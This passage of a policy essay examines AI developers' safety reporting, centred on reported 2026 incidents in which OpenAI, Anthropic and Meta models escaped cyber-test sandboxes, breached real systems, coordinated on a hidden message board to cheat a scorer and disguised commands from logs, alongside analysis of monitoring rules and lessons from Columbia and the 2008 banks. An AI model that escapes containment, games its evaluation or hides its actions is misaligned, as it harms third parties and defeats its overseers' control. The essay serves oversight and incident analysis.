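OpenAI kept its promise on testing. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, includes an offline sycophancy test on which lower scores are better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, and the main GPT-5 model that replaced it scored 0.052. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, the same kind of trial that had favoured HH, and found sycophantic answers 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

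OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. This is a sensible way to change the model, but if OpenAI used much the same scoring method in its tests, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery that the method detects. Outside research is somewhat reassuring. Digital Trends reports that researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

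OpenAI took longer to add tests for emotional reliance, which became part of its standard safety tests for future models in October 2025, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. GPT-5 had come out about two months earlier. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that more than 170 mental health experts helped with the related changes to ChatGPT, which reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%.

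The best evidence that behaviour can now block a launch is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and deception was on the list of blocking concerns from May 2025. But alignment tests had shown the problem. The hardest part of the promise, holding back a popular model because a few colleagues are uneasy, remains untested in public.

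Commercial pressure had returned by October 2025. That month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Altman later told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to a *Wall Street Journal* article reposted by Low (2025). OpenAI can use such signals safely if it also measures sycophancy and acts on the result, but it faced the same incentives as in April.

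A rule about launches also doesn't cover a model already on sale. OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but users protested and the company quickly restored it for paying subscribers. It retired the model on 13 February 2026, citing declining traffic. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had also said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain.

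In August 2025, OpenAI moved the roughly 14 researchers of the Model Behavior team, which had raised the original warning, into Post Training, the larger group that refines models after their initial training. Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality* reports that the team now answers to that group's leader, Max Schwarzer. The team can raise objections earlier but is less independent, as with OpenAI's later reorganisation of its preparedness work.

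## Cyber evaluations that reached real systems in 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, some of them broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also got into real systems during tests.

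These failures happened during the capability tests, before anyone had to weigh the results against safeguards for a launch. So the question is whether the people measuring a dangerous skill were in close enough contact with the people who were supposed to contain it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent research model that it never intended to release. The models worked as agents, taking long series of actions with software tools. They ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, as is usual in capability tests. The agents escaped the sandbox by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a service inside it that supplied software packages.

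In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI explains that the agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents also broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

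Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored their work so that they could cheat. They had found a way to generate the answers within hours but wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they got them.

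Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI took a week after the intrusion ended to recognise that its own models were responsible.

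### Warnings in May, June and July

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes in the package service, and by 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whom it told. Also on 26 May, more than six weeks before the main attack, agents doing unrelated work used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face.

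On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. The on-call responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Heavy use by the agents crashed the service on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, closed the known weaknesses and rebuilt it. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC.

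According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. On-call staff had already identified the board eight days earlier. This is the clearest reporting failure in the case. From the July evidence alone, leaders could reasonably have thought they had a damaged server to repair. With the May and June findings, they would have known that agents had been getting around their isolation for about six weeks and were likely to try again.

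OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should" have, which is the fairer judgment.

Poor communication doesn't seem to explain the whole incident, though, because in June the responders had the essential facts and decided to let the test continue. They may not have known about May, or they may have thought some probing was normal in a hacking test. Either way, a prompt report to the leaders would presumably have included their view that the matter wasn't urgent.

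### Who was responsible for containment

OpenAI's accounts describe the jobs people did more often than the teams they belonged to. They mention people who chose and ran the evaluation, others who maintained the sandbox, and security staff who watched the network. OpenAI also had AI systems that checked models' chains of thought (the reasoning models write out before acting) for misconduct, but it did not run those monitors on these evaluations.

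Evaluators' choices also affected containment. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and the test's creators had said that some might be impossible. Of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these 198. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to measure their maximum ability, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to find the board. Impossible tasks and long reasoning budgets both meant that the people maintaining the sandbox faced more determined attempts to get out, although an evaluator might see the first as a minor flaw in the measurement and the second as an improvement to it.

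OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox. But it had set the restrictions according to its "understanding of the threat at the time", and it was training the research model to be more persistent and better at working with other agents. Somebody needed to ask whether the old sandbox would contain the new model when the model faced impossible tasks and no monitor was reading its reasoning. OpenAI doesn't identify anyone who did. The company says its usual safety governance, including the SAG, reviewed the investigation and the repairs, but it doesn't mention such a review before the tests.

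The independent investigation doesn't settle this. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but the agreed scope left out the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where noted. Nearly all public information about which staff knew what therefore comes from OpenAI.

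Axios reports that the Alabama attorney general's office has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked the company to preserve internal documents, so more information may emerge. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents and whether a developer's planned countermeasures would work.

### Why nobody was reading the agents' reasoning

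OpenAI said on 18 August that it had focused its monitoring on employees' use of its frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error from rewards. It considered these the riskiest uses because they could combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. It had not monitored every run in which a model had tools.

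This was a resource choice. OpenAI already used its monitors on a large majority of its internal coding work, so it knew how to cover evaluations and had decided to put the effort elsewhere. It doesn't say that cost was the reason, but a company wouldn't need to rank uses by risk if it could monitor all of them cheaply, and OpenAI's later cost estimate suggests that monitoring is not cheap.

Ranking a coding agent with access to company systems as more dangerous than a sandboxed test agent made sense only if the sandbox was secure. If the test agent can reach systems outside the sandbox, it is probably the more dangerous of the two, because it is skilled at hacking, has reduced safeguards and has been told to attack something.

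By late May, some of OpenAI's staff had evidence of a leak. Telling the people who set monitoring priorities would have given them a good reason to change those priorities. A reporting gap may therefore have kept a bad choice in place for six weeks, but it didn't cause the choice. The flaws in the package service didn't cause it either. They explain how the agents escaped, but not why nobody was reading the agents' reasoning.

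The monitors would not have spoiled the test either. Unlike a filter that blocks hacking, a monitor that only reads a transcript and alerts a person does not affect the model's score unless someone stops the run.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but it may overstate how well the system works, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this sort of behaviour. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and nobody had acted on the one on 27 June.

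### OpenAI's new rules

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it now required monitoring of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools. For Astra, the requirement covers every use of the model with tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning.

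OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams together. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In the worst case, the pause could come about an hour after the system flags the concern, which would have been quick enough in July, when the agents took days to get from the internet into Hugging Face.

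Paging all three teams means no single team has to decide whether the others need to know. The new default may matter even more, because the responders on 27 June were looking for a reason to stop the test, whereas under the new rule they would need a reason to let it continue, and the only good reason is a false alarm. The June alert was real, but it came from a network tool, and in late August OpenAI was still working out which kinds of behaviour would require which response, so a similar alert might still not lead to a pause.

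OpenAI also promised to specify which teams must respond to a misalignment incident, and who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. Specifying who may approve a restart addresses the decision to resume testing on 7 July. The company is working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages don't respond.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the model runs it covers. A spokesperson said the company won't pass this cost on to customers, but it hasn't disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Outsiders therefore can't work out the full cost or how strongly managers might be tempted to cut it later.

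Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then restored work case by case. Its two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Amelia Glaese, a vice president for research and safety, said that staff could not continue their training runs until the runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The people who build the models therefore have a strong interest in fixing the containment.

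OpenAI also plans to rewrite the Preparedness Framework so that it covers monitoring, alignment and security together, during training as well as deployment.

The rules were tested on 20 September, when a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. OpenAI's system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. In July, 11 days had passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that exposed them. Detection and escalation had clearly improved by September, though containment had failed again. After the September incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research run's output within 35 seconds.

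Much of this depends on whether people and monitors can trust chains of thought. Fortune (2026) cites research, some of it by Anthropic scientists, which found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motives. The July agents also tried to disguise their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found small passages where agents had successfully made it look as though they had run a different command. OpenAI replies, in effect, that no tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors see. The two accounts may differ because the groups examined different logs.

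### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records, starting on 23 July. A week later, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models broke into real systems. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first review had missed. It then searched some 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious.

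The January break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the first three, in April, for about three months. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This criticism is harsh but hard to dispute. OpenAI discovered its break-in much sooner, although its agents had been far more conspicuous and their victim had already gone public.

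The environments were connected to the internet by mistake, so Anthropic's models didn't have to break out of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic had begun a company-wide security drive in April, moved roughly 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy, and expanded its containment and monitoring of agents used inside the company. But it concedes that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk tests as they happened but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

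The company has also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real, which it called biased reasoning, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and fifteen systems installed it. When researchers replayed parts of the episode with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

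A security team working alone might have cut off the internet connection and considered the incident resolved. Alignment researchers looked at the same transcripts and found a problem that fixing the network would not solve. OpenAI came to a similar view after July, when it wrote that such behaviour doesn't always fit neatly into its categories of safety or security incident. This is a good reason for both groups to examine an incident, whoever writes the report.

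Anthropic's response is quicker than OpenAI's in one respect, because a new classifier in its internal cyber evaluations blocks an escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused external cyber evaluations, briefly paused internal ones, and stopped some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

It also found weaknesses in its monitoring. One set of new monitors, which read transcripts after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the episode as a simulation. The live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. During earlier checks on training environments, human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false positives. Reviewers working under OpenAI's 30-minute rule could make the same mistake, particularly late at night after a run of false alerts.

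### Tests run by outside companies

Meta's case resembles Anthropic's. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system. The cause was a misconfiguration by an independent testing company, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

An error in the tester's own environment is not necessarily the tester's fault alone. The AI company supplies a model with reduced safeguards and usually knows most about what it can do, while the tester knows how the network is set up. Neither knows enough alone to judge whether the network will safely contain the model. In effect, the contract puts capability and containment in separate firms, with no shared manager to notice that each is relying on the other.

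The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. The institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions across its cyber tests, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by Anthropic models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It studied what the models did with the connection and reported the results itself.

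Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to:

- verify the network settings before each evaluation
- have the model try to escape the sandbox, offline and under close supervision
- confirm that each task is solvable in principle
- tell the model what it may and may not touch, as instructions
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

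The third item would have removed many of the tasks that led OpenAI's agents to the message board. The fourth replaces the false assurance in Anthropic's old prompts, which gave models a reason to treat real websites as fake. Anthropic doesn't specify who must confirm that a partner has carried out the checks. If the partner confirms this itself, Anthropic will again be relying on a network its own staff haven't examined.

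### Separate reporting or too much trust in the sandbox

The strongest explanation that doesn't involve separate reporting is that both companies trusted their test environments too much. They believed the environments were sealed, didn't verify it often or well enough, and put most of their live monitoring elsewhere.

This explains nearly all of what went wrong at Anthropic. As far as the public record shows, neither the company nor its testing partner knew about the open connections, so no team could have withheld the finding from another or decided to continue despite it. Separate documents weren't to blame either, since Anthropic had moved to a joint Risk Report in February and three of the four incidents happened after that. A company with separate reports had left the same gap in its monitoring as Anthropic.

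Misplaced trust also explains much of what happened at OpenAI. Engineers who are confident in a sandbox may well regard a message board inside it as a curiosity. But people there had the relevant findings in late May and again on 27 June. OpenAI hasn't identified anyone who had connected both sets of findings with the evidence of 5 July before testing resumed. The leaders of the response lacked facts that their colleagues already had, and OpenAI says they had not understood what the agents were doing.

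The responders' choice in June suggests that those facts might not have changed the decision. But the leaders in July were dealing with agents that had taken administrator control of a server, and a history of escapes would have made a quick restart much harder to defend. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July, the same day it connected the evidence. By then the agents had also hacked another company, which was itself a reason to act, so the block is only moderate evidence of what OpenAI would have done with fuller information two weeks earlier.

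The information therefore got lost between the staff who had seen the agents misbehave and the leaders of the security response, rather than between a capability report and a safety report. Combining OpenAI's two formal reports would have done little to prevent this, because the people who restarted the tests on 7 July weren't waiting for either one. They needed the history of the agents they were about to run again, and someone responsible for making sure they had it.

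## The Columbia accident and the bank losses of 2008

Most of what outsiders know about the AI incidents of 2026 comes from the companies involved. Officials had much better access when they examined how information moved inside NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and inside large banks before mortgage losses hit them in late 2007 and grew into the financial crisis of 2008. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven of its crew.

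In both cases, different offices held different parts of the evidence about one danger. But better communication alone might not have prevented either failure. The Columbia investigators wanted NASA's safety staff to be more independent and its risk analysis to cover the whole shuttle, but they did not recommend merging the offices.

### How NASA classified the foam

A shuttle consisted of a crewed orbiter, a large external fuel tank and two booster rockets. About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the tank and hit the orbiter's left wing, making a hole in the heat-resistant panels along its front edge. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere 16 days later, hot air entered through the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The board's 13 members spent nearly seven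 months on the case, and investigators examined more than 30,000 documents.

NASA's design rules forbade the tank to shed debris, yet foam came off on most flights. Some of the largest pieces came from a foam ramp, shaped by hand, near the point where the tank joined the orbiter. The board found that the ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures. NASA had overlooked two of these losses.

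After a loss of foam in 1992, two NASA offices closed the matter for different reasons. The Integration Office, at Johnson Space Center, called the damage an "accepted flight risk", meaning a real threat that NASA was willing to tolerate. The office in charge of the tank, at Marshall Space Flight Center, decided that foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue", meaning no threat at all. The next launch could go ahead under either label, so nobody had to settle which was right, and the same disagreement returned ten years later.

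In October 2002, the shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of the same ramp, which hit one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required NASA to fix the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. NASA had used this label for every earlier ramp loss it had noticed. This time, managers only told the tank office to find the cause, and the deadline slipped until after Columbia's flight.

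At the review before the next launch, the tank office's manager presented a slide claiming no added risk. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same area again. That estimate left out three known losses and any that might have occurred on flights without pictures. Those at the review deemed the foam loss an "accepted risk" and approved the launch without any change to the tank. The documents for the next review, which covered Columbia's own flight, do not discuss the October loss.

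The foam came from one part of the shuttle and threatened another, but the Integration Office covered every part except the orbiter. Boeing analysed hazards under a contract that, since 2001, had required analysis only within individual subsystems. The board found that nobody in the programme's management was responsible for assessing the risks to the shuttle as a whole. The Integration Office had a hazard report on debris strikes, but no procedure required anyone to update it after an anomaly, and nobody updated it after the one in October.

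### Three requests for images

Photo analysts spotted the strike the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. The analysts' chair, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, to obtain military images of Columbia in orbit. Engineers from NASA and its contractors then formed a Debris Assessment Team. On the sixth day of the flight, a contractor's manager asked again for images by phone, and Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, asked for them in an email to the head of an engineering office.

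Rocha emailed his request through the engineering department rather than to the managers running the mission, who later described it as something the engineers wanted rather than as an operational need. Hale, whom Page had asked first, began seeking the Defense Department's help on the seventh day, but Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, had him stop. Managers had been asking who required the images when they should have asked whether the images would be useful. The engineers took the refusal as the answer to their request, although it was partly a response to Page's earlier one.

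Without images, the team had to estimate the damage. For the heat-resistant tiles, they used a formula called Crater, which NASA had checked against debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam was an estimated 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this because Crater usually overestimated damage and did not account for a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile.

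The engineers used a similar formula for the panels on the wing's front edge, where the foam made the hole. It predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees, and one of the paths they considered had the foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees. But NASA had calibrated the formula with ice, which is denser than foam, so the engineers judged that the panel would hold.

The engineers' conclusion was wrong, so passing it on more efficiently would not have helped. But they knew their analysis was uncertain and still wanted the images. The Mission Management Team heard little of that uncertainty. A 40-minute briefing to the engineering support room became a three-minute item at the managers' meeting. Neither presentation covered damage to the front-edge panels, and no manager asked about it.

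But some people had seen evidence from both sides. Managers knew roughly how large and fast the foam was and where it had hit. Ham had also attended the review that approved flying after the October loss. Five days after Columbia's launch, she wrote of the argument for flying, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". So she knew the foam had hit the orbiter and that NASA's reasons for calling foam safe were weak, but she did not conclude that Columbia might be in danger.

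The board found that managers did not believe foam could seriously damage the shuttle, and that a trusted expert had agreed without doing any analysis. The managers expected the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, which was hard to do without the images. They were also under pressure to meet the launch schedule for the International Space Station. Each of these is a strong alternative explanation, because it could have led to the same decision even if everyone had read every report.

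NASA had responded differently when debris hit Atlantis in 1988. Mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. Columbia carried no arm on its last flight, but its crew could have inspected the damage on a spacewalk.

It's uncertain whether the images would have saved the crew. NASA later studied what it could have done, at the board's request. It assumed that the first images would be inconclusive and that a spacewalk would then reveal the hole. If managers had known of the damage before the seventh day, they might have been able to launch Atlantis in time to rescue the crew. The board considered this challenging but feasible if the preparations and countdown went without problems.

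### More independence and more integration

Safety staff attended both the engineers' and the managers' meetings but rarely challenged anyone. They depended on the shuttle programme for their funding and could not do their own detailed analyses. One safety manager at Johnson advised the programme and also ran a pre-launch safety review for NASA headquarters, so he was reviewing his own work. Hal Gehman, the board's chairman, described the organisational cause of the accident as "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances", according to Warwick.

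The board made three recommendations to change this:

- An independent Technical Engineering Authority should set technical standards, decide when to waive them, determine what counts as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle is ready to launch (R7.5-1). Headquarters should fund it, and it should have no responsibility for cost or schedule.
- The safety office at headquarters should have its own resources and direct authority over all the shuttle's safety staff (R7.5-2).
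- NASA should reorganise the Integration Office so that it can cover every part of the shuttle, including the orbiter (R7.5-3).

The first two recommendations would make safety decisions less dependent on the people who had to meet the launch schedule. The third would combine evidence about the tank and the orbiter. NASA needed both changes because an integration office under pressure to launch might have all the evidence and still call the foam harmless. If an independent safety office looked only at the tank, it might object to a launch for the wrong reason or see no reason to object.

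The Technical Engineering Authority would also do some of the integration itself, because the board wanted it to analyse hazards across the whole shuttle. Its members would be independent of the programme's managers but would still need to know the programme well. The board also complained that NASA's system safety engineers were too far removed from ordinary engineering to influence the shuttle's design. The same could happen to safety researchers at an AI company if independence meant they learned about a model only after other staff had finished it.

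The board cited the Aerospace Corporation as evidence for independent checks. The corporation verifies the US Air Force's rockets before launch and is free of schedule and cost pressures. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches that involved the corporation, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. However, Air Force and commercial launches probably differed in other ways too, including the rockets and the money available for testing.

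The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted lasting organisational changes because it expected NASA's caution after the accident to fade, as it had before. The board wrote that this "energy will inevitably dissipate over time". AI companies that tighten their procedures after an embarrassing incident may face the same problem.

### Mortgage losses at the banks

The Columbia board investigated one organisation that had failed, while bank regulators could compare firms that had lost a lot of money with others that had done better. Seven agencies from France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States carried out this comparison, according to the New York Fed's *Senior Supervisors Group Issues Report on Risk Management Practices* (2008).

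The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) covers eleven of the largest banks and securities firms. The regulators sent them a long questionnaire and met their senior managers in November 2007. They also drew on their ordinary supervision of the firms, and discussed their observations with industry representatives in February 2008.

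The main losses came from bets on American subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit. Banks bundled securities backed by these mortgages into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and divided each CDO into layers. The lowest layer took the first losses, and the top layer, called "super-senior", would lose money only after the layers below it had lost everything. Rating agencies gave the super-senior layers their highest rating, and some banks kept large amounts of these layers.

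These securities were too new to have a long price history, so some banks used the history of corporate bonds with the same rating to estimate how much the securities' prices might move. The two kinds of asset behaved very differently when borrowers defaulted on their mortgages, and those banks had underestimated their risk.

Banks could also underestimate their total exposure because no single unit saw all of it. The CDO business knew what it held but often valued it at or near face value. Specialists elsewhere in the bank had more sophisticated ways to judge credit risk, but the weaker firms relied on rating agencies for these securities. The treasury, which had to find cash for the whole bank, didn't always know what other units had promised to fund. Some banks also felt obliged to rescue investment vehicles they had set up off their balance sheets, even without a legal duty, because letting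 them fail would have hurt the banks' reputations. The Senior Supervisors Group reports that several firms discovered their total exposure to subprime mortgages was larger than they had first recognised.

Adding up exposures also matters because losses can occur at the same time. Suppose three units of a bank each correctly estimate that they have a 1 in 20 chance of a very bad year. If their risks are independent, the chance that all three have a very bad year at once is 1 in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). If all three depend on the same mortgages, the chance could be close to 1 in 20. Nobody could discover this from one unit's figures.

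The regulators found that the more successful firms generally shared information more effectively. Their senior executives, business managers and control staff discussed risks together, and some of these firms had identified the main dangers by mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge their holdings while this was still affordable. At the less successful firms, managers were slower to discuss the changing market with one another, and business units made some decisions on their own, some of which increased the firm's risk.

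The better firms also checked the credit quality of complex securities themselves. After the trouble began, they were more likely to sell a small share of their holdings to find out what buyers would pay. These sales gave managers direct evidence of a problem, as images of Columbia's wing might have done. The study can't show how much of the better firms' success came from sharing information rather than from having better information to share.

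Ignorance does not explain all the losses, since some managers recognised the risks and accepted them. The Senior Supervisors Group attributes much of the difference in losses between firms to strategic decisions to keep large super-senior holdings, although the firms that made those decisions did not fully understand the risks. If managers had known the total exposure, some might have reduced it and others might have considered the expected profits worth the risk.

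### Progress after the crisis

The first study covered events only to the end of 2007, before the worst of the crisis. For a second study, published in October 2009, the Senior Supervisors Group interviewed 13 firms at the end of 2008 and asked 20 to assess their own practices against recommendations from several earlier studies. According to the New York Fed, firms had made some progress but still had weaknesses in governance, incentives, information technology and internal controls that needed substantial work.

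A policy of sharing information is not enough if units' computer systems record that information in different ways. If one unit records a mortgage exposure by borrower and another records it by the name of the security, managers can meet every morning and still be unable to work out the bank's total. In the first study, some of the weaker firms could not easily combine their risks from market movements with the risk that trading partners would fail to pay. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, later issued principles on how banks should combine their risk data.

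Similar problems could arise at an AI company. One team might record test results by model and another safeguard failures by product, with no record of which model version each product used. Even willing staff would then struggle to match the two sets of findings.

### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

NASA had flown more than 100 external tanks before Columbia's last flight and could have tested a wing panel by firing foam at it, as the board later did. Banks knew which securities they owned, even if nobody had compiled a complete list. But the developers of a new AI model may not know about one of its most dangerous abilities, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. An AI company could therefore share every finding and still miss a serious danger, so joint reporting is a less complete remedy for AI companies than it would have been for NASA.

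But the difference is smaller than it appears, because long histories misled NASA and the banks. Shuttle managers treated 112 flights without fatal foam damage as evidence that foam was safe, and some banks relied on the price history of a different kind of bond. AI companies risk a similar mistake when they argue that a new model is safe because its predecessors were, or when they use a test that was hard for older models but is too easy for the new one. As with Crater, I think a decision-maker needs to know the range in which a test is reliable as well as its result.

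Banks can also express most of their exposures in money, while an AI company has no comparable unit for adding a model's skill at hacking to the weakness of a monitor. The Columbia board's remedies may be easier to apply, since they depend on who decides and who pays and don't require a common scale. But an independent authority needs standards to enforce, and AI companies are still developing many of theirs.

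Columbia's crew would have run short of clean air after about 30 days in orbit, but an AI company can usually keep a model unreleased while it runs more tests. The company loses much of this extra time if the model escapes its test environment or is already in use internally.

Hindsight makes all these cases look clearer than they were. The Columbia board recognized this and tried to reconstruct what NASA's staff had known when they made each decision. But its members already knew that the foam had destroyed the shuttle, and the bank regulators already knew which firms had lost money when they assessed how those firms were managed. Executives at a successful firm may also remember their discussions as more searching than they were.

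There are also too few cases to say how often separate reporting causes a disaster. The board compared Columbia with the shuttle Challenger, which NASA lost in 1986 after similar organisational failures, but both accidents happened in the same agency. NASA's divided responsibilities were also in place on many flights that landed safely. The bank study has a better comparison, but it covers only eleven firms and was presented as an interim assessment. To estimate the danger from separate reporting at AI companies, researchers would also need to study companies that reported separately and had no serious incident, and count their near misses.

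## A joint risk register

NASA's hazard report on debris strikes went out of date because nobody had to revise it. A risk register is a list of risks that someone is assigned to keep up to date. Each row describes one way harm could happen and names a person who must keep that risk within a limit. In a joint register, each row also lists evidence about capability beside evidence about safeguards.

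A company can adopt a register without merging any teams. Evaluators still measure what a model can do, and other staff still test the filters, but both groups enter their results in the same row.

### What goes in a row

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), also known as ISO 31000, is an international standard that gives general guidance for organisations of any kind. It recommends that they make risk management part of all their activities and respond promptly when risks change. ISO doesn't offer certification against the standard, so outsiders learn little from a company's claim to follow it.

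Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) provide a more practical template in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The template has columns for a description of the risk, its likelihood and impact, the planned response and its cost, the owner, and the current status. Longer notes go in a separate record linked to the row.

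The description of each risk needs to be specific. Quinn and colleagues point out that nobody can analyse an entry like "I'm worried about floods". A useful entry describes how a hurricane could cause a storm surge, which could flood the data centre, damage the file servers and interrupt business. "Cyber risk" is also too vague for an AI company. A criminal who uses a model to attack a bank and a model that breaks out of its own test may both depend on the same hacking skill, but they call for different safeguards, so each needs its own row.

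For an AI company, a row should include:

- the path to harm
- the owner
- the capability evidence
- the safeguard evidence, including where each safeguard runs
- the residual risk
- the limit on that risk
- the date of the next review
- the events that force an earlier review.

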